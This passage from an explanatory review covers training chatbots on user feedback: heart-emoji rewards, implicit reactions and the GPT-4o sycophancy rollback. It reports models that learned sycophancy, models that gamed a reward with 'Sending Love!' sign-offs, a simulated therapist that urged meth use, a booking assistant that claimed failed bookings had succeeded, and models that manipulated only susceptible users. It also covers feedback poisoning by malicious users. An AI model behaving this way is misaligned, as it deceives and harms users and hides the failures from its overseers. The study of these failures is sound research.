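where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that token. In one of their examples, a user wants a yes or a no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose the policy originally gave the first superfluous token a probability of 0.8, and gives it 0.08 after seeing the complaint. Then $A_i$ is ln 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. When the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change, so the policy learns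 almost nothing from it.

The researchers trained four open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. They also trained one of the models on 14,000 random conversations. The table gives results for two of the models. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and the next two columns give results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts.

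| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Mathematics and code | Creative writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

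The larger model's gains are small but consistent, even though the answers in the data came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than from the model being trained. Imitating those answers alone cut the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the users' reactions must have contributed something. Most of the benefit disappeared when random conversations replaced the selected ones. The selected conversations make up only about 3% of WildChat, which suggests that much of the raw data is noise.

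One source of noise is that a follow-up message can mean several things. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting answers to individual users, assumes that messages containing feedback lead on average to an answer the user likes better. It allows for exceptions when the model misunderstands the feedback, the user is just moving on to the next part of the task, or the user's goals have changed.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method also assumes that the policy is right to change its answer after seeing the user's reply. Suppose it correctly says to throw the chicken out, and the user replies, "I've always reheated it and I've been fine." If the policy tends to give in when users push back, "throw it out" becomes less likely once it has seen that reply, and training teaches it to give the wrong answer next time even without pushback. The researchers show that, under idealized assumptions, their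 method maximizes how much the user likes the answer, not how accurate it is.

### Training on a heart emoji

Meta tested learning from users in a working product, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Meta AI users can attach a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction, to a response, though only about one response in 1,000 gets one. The team chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

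The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million responses to predict which would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on the first two at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

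| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

If the baseline was close to the usual one heart per 1,000 responses, the largest gain added about three hearts per 10,000. The most visible change was the chatbot's more cheerful tone. Its helpfulness and safety scores both fell, although the paper's introduction says that training maintained them. Helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

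When the team put too much weight on hearts, the policy learned to end its responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they end a conversation on a friendly note, so a warm goodbye predicts a heart even though it isn't what made the response good. Length is the same kind of shortcut in ordinary preference pairs. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward model to counteract this.

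### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

A chatbot that learns from approval can become sycophantic, agreeing with people and flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the chatbot was praising poor ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April because of this sycophancy.

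*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI on 2 May 2025, describes an update that made a model not only flatter users but also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed sometimes favor more agreeable answers. OpenAI also believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish separate tests of each change, so the ratings' role is OpenAI's judgment and not a measured effect.

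Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. A live test that measures users' approval can't show that a chatbot is sycophantic. Meta's test had the same limitation, which is why Han and colleagues recommend using their heart predictor only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

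*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed that training on user approval can teach a model worse behavior than flattery. Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on the ratings of simulated users. A model that acted as a therapist learned to encourage harmful behavior, in one case telling a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

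The models learned this even when only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, and they treated everyone else normally. To see why so few are enough, suppose manipulation raises approval by 0.5 among the 2% and lowers it by 0.5 among the rest. A policy that manipulated everyone would lose 0.48 on average, so training would discourage it. A policy that recognized the susceptible users from what they write and manipulated only them would gain 0.5 in each of those conversations and lose nothing elsewhere. Its average approval would rise by only 0.01, so a developer who looked only at averages would see nothing wrong.

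Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful answers. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. All their users were simulated, and real people may be less predictable. But the experiment shows that a policy with a better grasp of language isn't necessarily safer under this kind of training, since picking out the susceptible users itself requires understanding.

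### When the user can't see the failure

Users reward sycophancy because they enjoy it, but they can also sincerely approve of failures. Kongsilp studied this simpler problem by having small Qwen3 models work through 30 tasks a day and training them each night on the attempts that some judge had accepted. One set of experiments used WebShop, a simulated online store. In the later ones, the simulated shoppers behaved more like people, and some gave up politely or moved on without comment.

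The next table shows average scores out of 100 on test purchases after 14 days. The separate reader is a small language model that receives the request and the user's reaction but not the shopping model's actions.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Shoppers | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | Plain | 14.2 |
| The model's own judgment | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment, with the shopper's words | Plain | 23.1 |
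| Separate reader, second version | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Separate reader, third version | Realistic | 45.1 |
| The true outcome | Either | 62 to 63 |

The average for the reader's second version combines very different results. Two of the five runs ended at 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In each of those three, the reader had wrongly scored one to three polite goodbyes as successes. For example, one shopper who had got nothing wrote that this was perfectly fine and thanked the assistant for trying, and the reader gave that attempt full marks.

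For the third version, Kongsilp had the reader first decide whether a reaction was a clear verdict. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although failures made up at most 10% of the attempts they learned from. They learned from only about two attempts a day, a tenth as many as the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

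He also ran the third version on τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the simulated customer can't see the database that records whether a booking changed. The reader interpreted the customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had sincerely thanked it. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter agent completed fell from 23% to 4%. Using the true outcome instead of the reader's judgment, the share still fell, but only to 13%. With three runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

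These experiments have clear limits. A company that owns the resulting intellectual property funded them, the models were tiny, and in WebShop they mostly learned just to complete a purchase. Kongsilp also designed the third reader after seeing how the second had failed, and included an example of that failure in its guidelines. But the customer-service result would hold even with a perfect reader, which would still treat thanks as positive feedback when the person doesn't know that the booking failed or that the toxins survive reheating.

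### Privacy, misuse and forgetting

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a paid rater, and many don't expect their conversations to become training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that using such data requires transparency and consent. Kongsilp chose small models partly because they can learn on a user's own device, so the conversations never leave it. The method in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) would require collecting more data. Its reward model takes users' implicit signals as an input, so developers have to show people the policy's answers and record their reactions in every round of training.

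Any user can try to corrupt a system that learns from its users. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious user could praise harmful answers until the model learns to give them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from this kind of manipulation. Paid raters can be careless, but developers choose them and can drop the bad ones.

Continual training can also erode skills that the feedback doesn't cover. In Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, about three quarters of the lessons drawn from the true outcome came from airline tasks. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practiced. Chen and colleagues think their model probably lost some general abilities while it learned their game. But Kleine Buening and colleagues found little loss on most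 of their benchmarks, and their 8-billion-parameter model learned three compatible preferences from simulated users one after another without losing the earlier ones.

### What interprets the reaction

Most methods that learn from users' feedback still need a model that understands language, either to interpret a person's reaction or to predict what it would have been.

| Method | What the person provides | What turns it into a training signal |
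|---|---|---|
| Suhr and Artzi | Button presses | Fixed arithmetic |
| Kojima and colleagues | Their route and two yes-or-no answers | Fixed rules |
| ReSpect | The next message | A prompted language model |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | The next message | The policy itself |
| Kongsilp | The next message or action | A small trained language model |
| Jin and colleagues | Follow-up messages and past conversations | Language models that classify and rewrite, and a reward model |
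| Han and colleagues | Heart emojis | A reward model |

Han and colleagues' method is still fully exposed to the reward model's weak grasp of language. A heart reaction needs no interpretation, but so few responses get one that a reward model has to predict hearts for the rest, and it can base those predictions on tone or a friendly goodbye. Jin and colleagues also use a reward model, to rank answers and to discard bad rewrites.

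The methods that learn from the user's next message have a smaller version of the problem, because recognizing "that's not what I asked" as a complaint takes less knowledge than judging advice about bacteria. Their mistakes are also limited to answers that somebody received, whereas a reward model can give a high score to nonsense that no person has seen. A policy can still learn to produce answers that draw misleading reactions, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did.

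Only the two CerealBar methods use no model to interpret feedback. This was possible because players saw the result of each instruction within seconds and the game made success easy to define. Even so, the policy had to learn on its own which features of the situation had led players to approve.

Kongsilp suggests extending this approach to ordinary products by learning from purchases, returns and cancellations instead of from what people say. A shopper may be polite to the system and still leave without buying anything, and a returned item can reveal a fault that the buyer didn't notice at first. The drawback is that outcomes can take time to appear. Someone who follows bad advice about chicken may fall ill hours after the conversation ends, and has no particular reason to go back and tell the chatbot.
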